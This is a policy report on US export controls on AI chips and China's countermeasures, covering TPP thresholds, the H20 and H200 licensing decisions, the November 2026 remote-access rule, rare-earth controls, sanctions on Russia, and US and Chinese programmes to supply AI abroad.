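BIS controls a product by listing it and requiring a licence to export it to certain destinations. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all applications, while under "case-by-case review" an exporter has a real chance of approval. BIS can therefore allow or block a trade by changing how it reviews applications, without changing the list. Countries under a US arms embargo, known as group D:5, get the strictest treatment. The group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

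The controls also depend on a company's nationality. Since November 2023, exporting advanced chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore has required a licence, just as exporting them to its parent in Shanghai would. After the Trump administration dropped a broader rule in 2025, some exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains.

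Sellers need a licence to send anything covered by US export rules to an organisation on the Entity List, and BIS usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial. In March 2025 it added about 80 organisations, more than 50 of them Chinese. They included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which US officials accused of developing large models for military purposes. The academy called the decision wrong and baseless, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It had invited Western researchers to discuss AI safety at its 2023 conference. The rules exempt published research, but a listing gives American laboratories a reason to avoid closer contact.

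A company named on a list can easily escape it by setting up a new company. In September 2025 BIS tried to prevent this by extending listings to firms at least half owned by listed companies. That November it suspended the change for a year (BIS, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025), and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a law that covered only exports from American soil would miss most of them. The foreign direct product rule therefore applies US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses at least one of these, so the rule covers almost any advanced AI chip. The chip remains subject to US controls after a foreign company builds it into a server. Foreign firms mostly comply because Washington could otherwise cut them off from American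 technology, which is the chokepoint effect Farrell and Newman described.

BIS also controls the machines that make chips. According to Converge Digest's *Summary of new U.S. multilateral controls on advanced semiconductors* (2022), the October 2022 rules covered equipment for Chinese factories making logic chips of the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or better, and set similar limits for memory. Americans also need a licence to help such factories. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI processor, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). These measures matter as much as the chip controls because they limit how fast China can replace the chips it cannot buy.

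### Measuring a chip

Since 2023 the main threshold has been a score called total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can do each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. The formula doubles the figure because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. It also multiplies by bit length, the number of bits in each number, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both.

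Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100, a restricted chip, at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and that the rule doesn't count. Without it, the H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion operations a second, or 74 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368.

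Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence. To stop buyers from combining many small chips, BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 needs a licence if its density is at least 1.6, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9. It was therefore 32 points of TPP below the first of these density rules and 0.3 points of density below the second.

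| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Sale to China at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | licence, case by case |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | about 12,500 | made in China |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | licence, case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 1,307 | about 20,900 | licence, case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 to 2,500 | 36,000 to 40,000 | presumption of denial |

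TPP does not measure memory speed. How fast a chatbot answers often depends on how quickly the chip can read the model's parameters from memory. The H20 reads from memory faster than the original H100, so it could outperform the H100 at some of this work with 15 per cent of its TPP. BIS took memory speed into account when it rewrote its policy in January 2026.

### From the first rule to the diffusion rule

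When the Biden administration announced the controls in October 2022, it gave military reasons. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said he wanted to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. His colleague Thea Kendler added that China was using supercomputers to monitor its own citizens.

The first rule restricted a chip only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia lowered the data rate to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100 at the precisions used to train AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

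BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing the limit on data transfer rates between chips with limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because China was getting chips through third countries, according to a Mondaq legal summary. Nvidia then released the H20. Each time BIS set a limit, Nvidia designed a chip just below it, which was legal and gave Chinese developers many months of supply.

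In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control chip exports worldwide with its AI diffusion rule, which divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. In most other countries, buyers could together import the equivalent of up to 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if their government signed a security agreement with Washington. An approved national company could buy up to 320,000 over two years, according to TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*. The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models.

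The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule as a way to spread American technology while keeping rivals from training advanced systems. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top group, so Poland and Portugal faced limits that France did not, even though all three belong to the same single market. BIS never enforced the rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it, complaining that it burdened companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class.

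### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration reversed itself, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying them.

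Trump went further on 8 December 2025, saying he would allow sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. BIS now judges applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit is just above the TPP of AMD's MI325X and far below that of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

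The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders. A US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could ship 500,000 to China, with the computing power of about 630,000 Huawei 910Cs.

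Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor at BIS, said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The policy is hard to reconcile with the original reason for the controls, since the H200 calculates as fast as the H100, which BIS set out to keep from China in 2022. The rules are also oddly stricter for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, where BIS still presumes denial of licences for the same chips.

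### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026 the controls covered where chips went and who received them. Chinese companies that could not import Blackwell chips could rent time on them in Southeast Asia, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to address this. On 16 November BIS used its existing powers to release a rule that controls the chips according to who will use them, which avoids having to treat cloud computing itself as an export. The rule took effect on 19 November and is meant to close the route through data centres in third countries, according to BIS's notice, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*.

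Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which BIS considers likely diversion points. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The requirement doesn't apply if the final recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the parties file monthly reports on the parties, chips and quantities involved, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless only preapproved companies take part.

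A separate requirement applies worldwide, including to American cloud companies. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. If the data centre's operator won't identify its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows this. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, so a Chinese shopping or video app could still rent chips abroad to rank what its users see.

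A Malaysian company that wants to buy 10,000 H200s needs a licence because it is in Malaysia. If it later rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer, it provides about 32 million TPP and needs another authorisation, even though the chips are already installed. Renting out 500 would provide about 8 million, which is under the limit. But Holland & Knight note that BIS has long considered chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company remotely uses more than half the computing power. On this reading, a data centre with 600 chips would need a licence to rent 400 of them to the developer, even though 400 chips are also under the limit. An American cloud company could install 10,000 chips in Malaysia by filing monthly reports, so the rules put Malaysian firms at a disadvantage in their own country.

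The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months, so a Chinese company that stayed just below the limit could repeat that run in about five months. But at 40 per cent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H200s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's law. A company could rent just under the limit at several sites to answer users' questions, but not to train one very large model, because sites that share work count as one.

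After the rule, BIS made its first additions to the Entity List in more than a year. On 23 November it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, along with six other companies. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion, and Megaspeed denies any diversion. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that the listing lacked the usual footnote extending restrictions to foreign-made goods. A BIS spokesperson replied that shipping advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is unlawful wherever they come from, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

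Nvidia had lobbied against the November rule, arguing that it would hurt the United States. In the days before its release, Chinese AI companies tried to reserve capacity abroad, which suggests they expected the rule to affect them.

### China's computing power

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's known large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of all such capacity, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose theirs. The size of the American lead is uncertain, but missing data are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

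Huawei's output is also uncertain. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but private estimates were several times higher. Part of the difference comes from Huawei's stock of foreign-made dies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies that reached Huawei through an intermediary, despite the controls. A 910C contains two dies, so this would be enough for about a million chips. Huawei's recent sales may therefore be a weaker measure of Chinese factories' capacity than they appear. BIS responded to the diversion in January 2025 by requiring chip factories to vet their customers more carefully.

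McGuire, who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year and about 2 per cent in 2027. He expected Huawei's output to grow, but more slowly than Nvidia's.

Estimates of diversion vary even more. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 2.2 billion, nearly as much as that of the million H20s analysts expected Nvidia to sell legally in China that year. Smuggling on that scale would be a serious gap in the controls, but 10,000 chips would make little difference.

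### How far behind Chinese models are

In January 2026, Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models on an index that combines many benchmarks. An American model had led throughout the period since 2023, and Chinese models had reached the same level an average of seven months later. The lag had ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates are similar for open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute cited outside estimates that they lagged closed models by four to eight months. Epoch had estimated a lag of about three months that October, using its own index. The United States and China have both released stronger models since, so these figures describe the years of the first controls, not the present.

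A lag in months is also an imperfect measure. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, which would make the lag look shorter. American companies keep some models to themselves for months before release. If AI improves faster, a seven-month lag means a bigger difference in what the models can do.

Chinese developers have nonetheless stayed closer to their American rivals than their share of the world's chips would suggest. Epoch estimated that the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a fifth of its rival's computing power would reach a given size of training run a year later, but the observed lag has averaged seven months. More efficient methods may partly explain the difference, and Chinese developers may also be learning from American models, which chip controls don't prevent. In February 2026, Anthropic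 accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training.

### Preserving a lead or speeding up substitution

Supporters of the controls argue that developers need computing power to train models, run experiments and serve customers, and that China cannot make enough chips for all three. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. This is strong evidence that the controls hurt, since exaggerating his dependence on American products would not help him with his investors or his government. Supporters add that Chinese companies would be unlikely to accept the cost and legal risk of renting chips in Malaysia if they had enough at home.

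Opponents of the controls argue that Huawei gains every sale that Washington forbids. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. The money Chinese customers would have spent on Nvidia chips can pay for Chinese research instead, and programmers who used Nvidia's software have a reason to learn Huawei's software. SIA (2024), the American chip industry's trade association, told BIS that foreign markets provide more than 80 per cent of US chip sales and pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. SIA and Nvidia both have an interest in selling more, but the mechanism they describe is plausible.

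The chip controls remove Huawei's strongest competitor, which helps Huawei if it lacks customers. If it instead lacks machines and memory, it cannot make many more chips even with more customers, and the controls raise its profits before they raise its output. SMIC's known difficulties suggest that this shortage will be the main limit for the next few years. After that, the profits may pay for better Chinese machines. The controls could therefore preserve the US lead in the 2020s but shorten it in the 2030s. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how soon the most dangerous AI systems arrive, and also on whether the United States uses the time to work on AI safety.

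The data are not enough to determine how much of China's progress towards independence is due to the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that in 2014 China adopted its plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. The first AI chip controls came eight years later. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed them, so Chinese policy caused some of Nvidia's losses. A defender of Nvidia's position would answer that Beijing turned away from American chips because Washington had shown it could cut them off, and the sales figures are consistent with both explanations.

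The data also can't show how far behind Chinese models would be without any controls, or with strict ones. China had access to the A800 for about a year, the H800 for about seven months and the H20 for longer than either, and it used smuggled and rented chips throughout. The seven-month lag therefore arose under leaky controls and is weak evidence of what strict controls would do. The data do rule out the stronger claims on both sides. The controls haven't stopped China from building very capable models, and in their first three years they didn't lead it to make enough chips to do without foreign ones.

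The November rule may give a better test. If BIS refuses most licences, Chinese companies will lose much of their rented capacity from mid-February 2027. If their lag then grows over the following year, that would suggest that the rented chips mattered. But the test will not be reliable if Washington approves large H200 sales at the same time.

Washington now treats the controls as something it can trade. It suspended the rule on companies owned by listed firms as part of a truce in which Beijing suspended its own controls on rare earths. According to a June Reuters report summarised in Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*, the United States has also held back from blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid angering Beijing. Washington could also offer to relax controls in talks about AI safety,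 but so far the clearest exchange has been for minerals.

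## China's countermeasures and the sanctions on Russia

Minerals give China its strongest leverage against American chip controls. Chinese companies refine most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and chip-making machines. They produce nearly all the world's raw gallium, which goes into radar and power chips. Beijing also limits how many American chips its own companies may buy. Russia has no comparable leverage, and since 2022 it has mostly looked for ways around Western sanctions.

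### Controls on minerals

China has required licences for exports of gallium and germanium since August 2023, a requirement it announced three days after the Netherlands published new controls on chip-making machines. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its own controls, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. It also stopped nearly all sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and ordered stricter checks on graphite. The notice prohibits anyone in a third country from passing these Chinese goods to an American buyer.

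The ban caused shortages in the United States, and some companies brought the metals in through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). Reuters found that in the months after the ban the United States imported more antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico than in almost the previous three years combined. Some buyers therefore got around the mineral ban, as others did the chip controls. China's hold also varies by metal. The US Geological Survey estimates that it produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025 but only 36 per cent of mined antimony, for which American buyers have more alternatives.

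Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage. In April 2025, after Donald Trump announced new tariffs, China began to require licences to export seven of them, including the dysprosium and terbium that keep magnets working at high temperatures. The following month Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets.

In October 2025 China extended its controls to goods made abroad. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would have needed Beijing's permission to export certain magnets, magnet parts and chip-making materials if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. A Japanese factory that put $2 of Chinese dysprosium into a $1,000 magnet assembly could not have sold it to South Korea without a Chinese permit. The notice also barred sales to firms at least half owned by companies on China's export control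 lists. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this provision mirrors the American rule of the previous month.

Under the notice, Chinese officials would have judged applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or less, for advanced memory, or for research on AI "with potential military uses", a phrase that could cover almost any frontier model. Case-by-case review lets officials delay an export or attach conditions to it without refusing it, as the think tank CSIS explains in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*.

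### The truce and its deadlines

The part of the notice that covered foreign-made goods never took effect. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The following month, China suspended the October controls and the ban on mineral sales to the United States for about a year. The ban was due to return after 27 November 2026.

On 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports until 27 January 2027. It had already extended the pause on its October controls until 10 January, the new end date of the truce between Beijing and Washington. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stresses that Beijing has suspended only some restrictions and kept its licensing system. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*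 (2026) also reports that the April 2025 licensing requirements remain in force.

| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium and antimony | in force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military | in force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | in force |
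| Controls on five more rare earths and on foreign-made goods (October 2025) | suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The end dates are a form of pressure because the restrictions return unless Beijing acts, so China could have retaliated in November by letting the date pass. Short extensions also favour a country whose rival needs more time to find a substitute. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai, quoted in Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир'я до 2027 року* (2026), is confident that the United States cannot end its reliance on Chinese rare earths in two months. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, says Beijing wanted a longer extension than Washington did, so China also seems to value stability.

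### Limits on buying American chips

Beijing uses purchase limits to protect its chipmakers from Nvidia. In late 2025 the government told new data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters story carried by Free Malaysia Today (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The guidance could affect a large part of the market, because AI data centres have received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, by Reuters' count.

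Private companies also need Beijing's permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, although Washington had cleared Chinese groups to buy up to 100,000 each. Reuters put the American limit at 75,000. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland.

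By November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Their total processing performance equals that of about 760,000 Huawei 910Cs. China's government was keeping out a large amount of computing power that Chinese companies wanted and the US government was willing to let Nvidia sell.

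The best argument for the limits is that Chinese companies will adapt their software to Huawei's chips only if they cannot easily buy Nvidia's. They already use domestic chips to answer many of their users' questions, but most still train their models on Nvidia's. The limits probably do less for Huawei's output, which depends more on chipmaking machines and memory than on orders. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the July approvals as temporary relief for training and thought self-sufficiency was still the aim.

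### Sanctions on Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan and other partners cut off most exports of chips, computers and telecoms equipment to Russia. Washington also restricted exports to Russia of foreign goods made with American technology, and Taiwan's TSMC stopped making the Elbrus and Baikal processors that Russian companies had designed. In October 2025 the EU also barred its companies from providing AI and high-performance computing services to organisations in Russia. Moscow considers the sanctions illegal because the UN Security Council did not approve them. In 2022 it restricted exports of neon, a gas used in chip-making lasers, but chipmakers found other suppliers.

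In the spring of 2022 Russia legalised parallel imports, which are goods imported without the maker's consent. They often come through traders in Turkey, Hong Kong or the United Arab Emirates. These imports soon made up for the lost trade in ordinary chips, measured by value. The Kyiv School of Economics, which supports tighter sanctions, found that Russia's semiconductor imports rose from $1.8 billion in 2021 to $2.5 billion in 2022. These totals do not show how many chips arrived, and a price rise of about 40 per cent would account for the whole increase.

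Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024 the prices Russia paid for Chinese goods under Western export controls rose by 87 per cent on average, compared with 9 per cent for other countries buying similar goods from China. Russia's spending on ball bearings rose by 76 per cent while the quantity it bought fell by 13 per cent, so each bearing cost about twice as much. The price increase for AI chips may differ from this average.

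One shipment shows that large numbers of AI chips could reach Russia despite the sanctions. Bloomberg found that between April and August 2024 an Indian pharmaceutical company exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia for about $300 million. This type of server holds eight of the best processors from Nvidia or AMD, so the shipment may have contained nearly 8,900 of them. That is about twice what Russia's draft rules would require for a "sovereign" model but less than a tenth of the number planned for an EU gigafactory. The servers cost about $270,000 each, which does not seem much more than elsewhere. Uncertainty may be a bigger problem than price, since a buyer cannot count on the next delivery, a repair or a warranty. German Gref, the head of Sber, said in 2023 that graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, were the hardest hardware to replace.

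China supplies Russia with many electronics but probably few AI chips of its own. American officials said about 90 per cent of Russia's microelectronics imports in 2023 came from China, a figure that includes Western chips resold by Chinese and Hong Kong traders. Beijing says it strictly controls dual-use exports and does not arm either side in the war in Ukraine. Chinese firms also have reasons to be cautious about selling to Russia. In December 2023 Washington threatened to punish foreign banks that financed Russia's war industry, and in March 2024 Chinese exports to Russia were about 16 per cent lower than a year earlier. Huawei cannot meet demand for AI processors even in China, so it has little to spare for Russian customers.

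### Europe on both sides

The EU restricts technology exports and is also harmed by other countries' restrictions. Member states issue their own export licences, so the Dutch government controls what ASML may sell. Under American pressure, it has kept the company's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. In September 2023 it began to require licences for the more advanced immersion machines, which print circuits through a thin layer of water, and a year later it added two older models. SMIC uses immersion machines to make its 7-nanometre chips.

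At first the export controls encouraged Chinese factories to buy the machines they could still get, and China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2024. The controls blocked the best machines without immediately reducing China's capacity to make older chips. They also exposed ASML to retaliation, because its machines contain several rare earths. Caixin Global (2025) named ASML among the companies that China's October 2025 controls would probably affect. China's April 2025 licensing rules had already hurt other European firms. In June 2025 the car suppliers' association CLEPA said that Beijing had granted only about a quarter of its members' applications and that some production lines had stopped.

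In the autumn of 2025 the United States, the EU and China were drawn into a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Nexperia belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which Washington had blacklisted, and on 29 September the new American ownership rule extended those restrictions to Nexperia. A day later the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions, citing serious failings in how the company was run and a risk that its technology would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended its Chinese chief executive. According to court papers, US officials had said in June that he would probably have to go if Nexperia wanted an exemption, but the Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure.

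China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages most of the company's chips. Within weeks Honda had to cut production in North America, and Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages. The Dutch government had legal control of the headquarters in Nijmegen but could not make the Dongguan plant ship anything. China allowed some exports again after the Busan summit, largely because Trump and Xi had dealt with the issue in their truce, which they negotiated without the EU. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. The court kept the chief executive suspended and in February 2026 ordered an investigation of the company.

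### Bargaining over minerals, chips and AI together

Washington and Beijing now negotiate over minerals, tariffs and AI at the same meetings, often through the same people. Linking these subjects can make agreement easier, because each side can give way on what matters less to it. A government that finds an AI dialogue hard to justify at home may accept it as part of a package that also brings mineral supplies or lower tariffs. But a dispute over chips can then put the AI dialogue at risk.

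Linking an AI dialogue to a trade deal can improve its chances, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a dialogue negotiated separately has a 40 per cent chance of starting and, once started, a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year, which gives an overall chance of 36 per cent. As part of a trade package, it might have an 80 per cent chance of starting, but it would last only if the trade truce lasted too. If the truce has a 70 per cent chance of lasting and the two risks are independent, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent. With these numbers, linkage helps only if the truce has a better than 50 per cent chance of lasting. Governments might therefore do best to start an AI dialogue within a trade deal and separate it from the deal afterwards.

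The Washington summit of September 2026 is the best example of linkage helping cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the truce extension on 23 September and discussed an AI dialogue with China's leaders, including an incident channel, which would be a fixed line for warnings about serious AI accidents or attacks. According to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026), the outcome combined the extension with plans for AI communication, talks on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods and a coal deal. However, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) describes AI as a separate area of discussion, and there is no public evidence that either side made a trade concession to get the channel. The truce more likely helped by making the visit possible and giving both leaders a reason to announce results.

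Linkage threatened the talks two months later, when on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, Washington released its rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", though China's own suspended rules on rare earths would also reach foreign companies.

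The summit went ahead, and Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the curbs, sat beside Trump. According to the Chinese account, there would be more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders did not announce when the tariff cuts would start. Five days later China extended its suspension of the mineral ban. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thinks Beijing is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch", according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If he is right, China was trying to limit the damage from linking the two without giving up its leverage.

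New tariffs could test that separation. On 25 November Washington proposed a tariff of 20 per cent on a large share of Chinese goods, rising to as much as 40 per cent if negotiations fail, according to Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China* (2026). The tariff would probably take effect in February or March 2027. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the overall rate would stay within the level agreed with China. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December. If they let the truce lapse on 10 January, the October 2025 controls on rare earths will return unless Beijing extends their suspension separately. The AI dialogue would then have to continue without the trade deal that accompanied its launch.

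## Competing to supply AI to other countries

While the United States and China bargain with each other over chips and minerals, both are trying to supply AI to other countries. The EU and Russia want some of the same customers but have less to sell. A supplier earns money and may also gain influence over the buyer's rules, data and later purchases. Governments announce far more AI deals than they deliver, so the table lists announcements and deliveries separately.

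| | Main offer | Announced | Evidence of delivery or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | packages from chips to applications | 33 groups of exporters; 26 signatories of Pax Silica | licence for up to 35,000 advanced chips for one Emirati company (2025) |
| China | free open-weight models, cloud services, training | data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands | about 17% of downloads of new open models (2025) |
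| European Union | investment, shared computing, market access | €400 billion of foreign investment by 2027, in all sectors | six non-members chosen for remote access to EU computing sites |
| Russia | cheaper models adapted to local needs | an AI alliance of 28 countries | home market for AI software of about $318 million (2025) |

### American packages

In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The order's aim, quoted in CyberScoop, is to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". The department now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program.

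The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each consortium of companies to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should be American, though a consortium that falls short may still be accepted. The Commerce Department counts value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, so it is unclear how much of the value of an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan qualifies.

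The programme is much stricter about China. No member, subcontractor, local partner or model developer may be under the control of a "country of concern". A package could include an open-weight model from France's Mistral if an American company ran it, but not Alibaba's Qwen. These terms do not stop the buyer from using Qwen in another ministry. However, the chips remain subject to US export controls, and Washington can attach conditions to their licences.

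On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 consortia, selected from 78 applications. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 companies leading them and notes that selection is not an export contract. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will show the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The chosen companies get priority in licence reviews and referrals for federal finance, but are not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a customer.

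Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the program could approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Their concern is reasonable, because Salesforce, which leads one of the consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply with a single deal and only the layers it needs, which makes it easier to submit a sale they have already negotiated.

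### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the State Department's partnership for securing the minerals, energy, chips and data centres behind AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories of the partnership's founding declaration in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026. Paraguay became the 26th in October.

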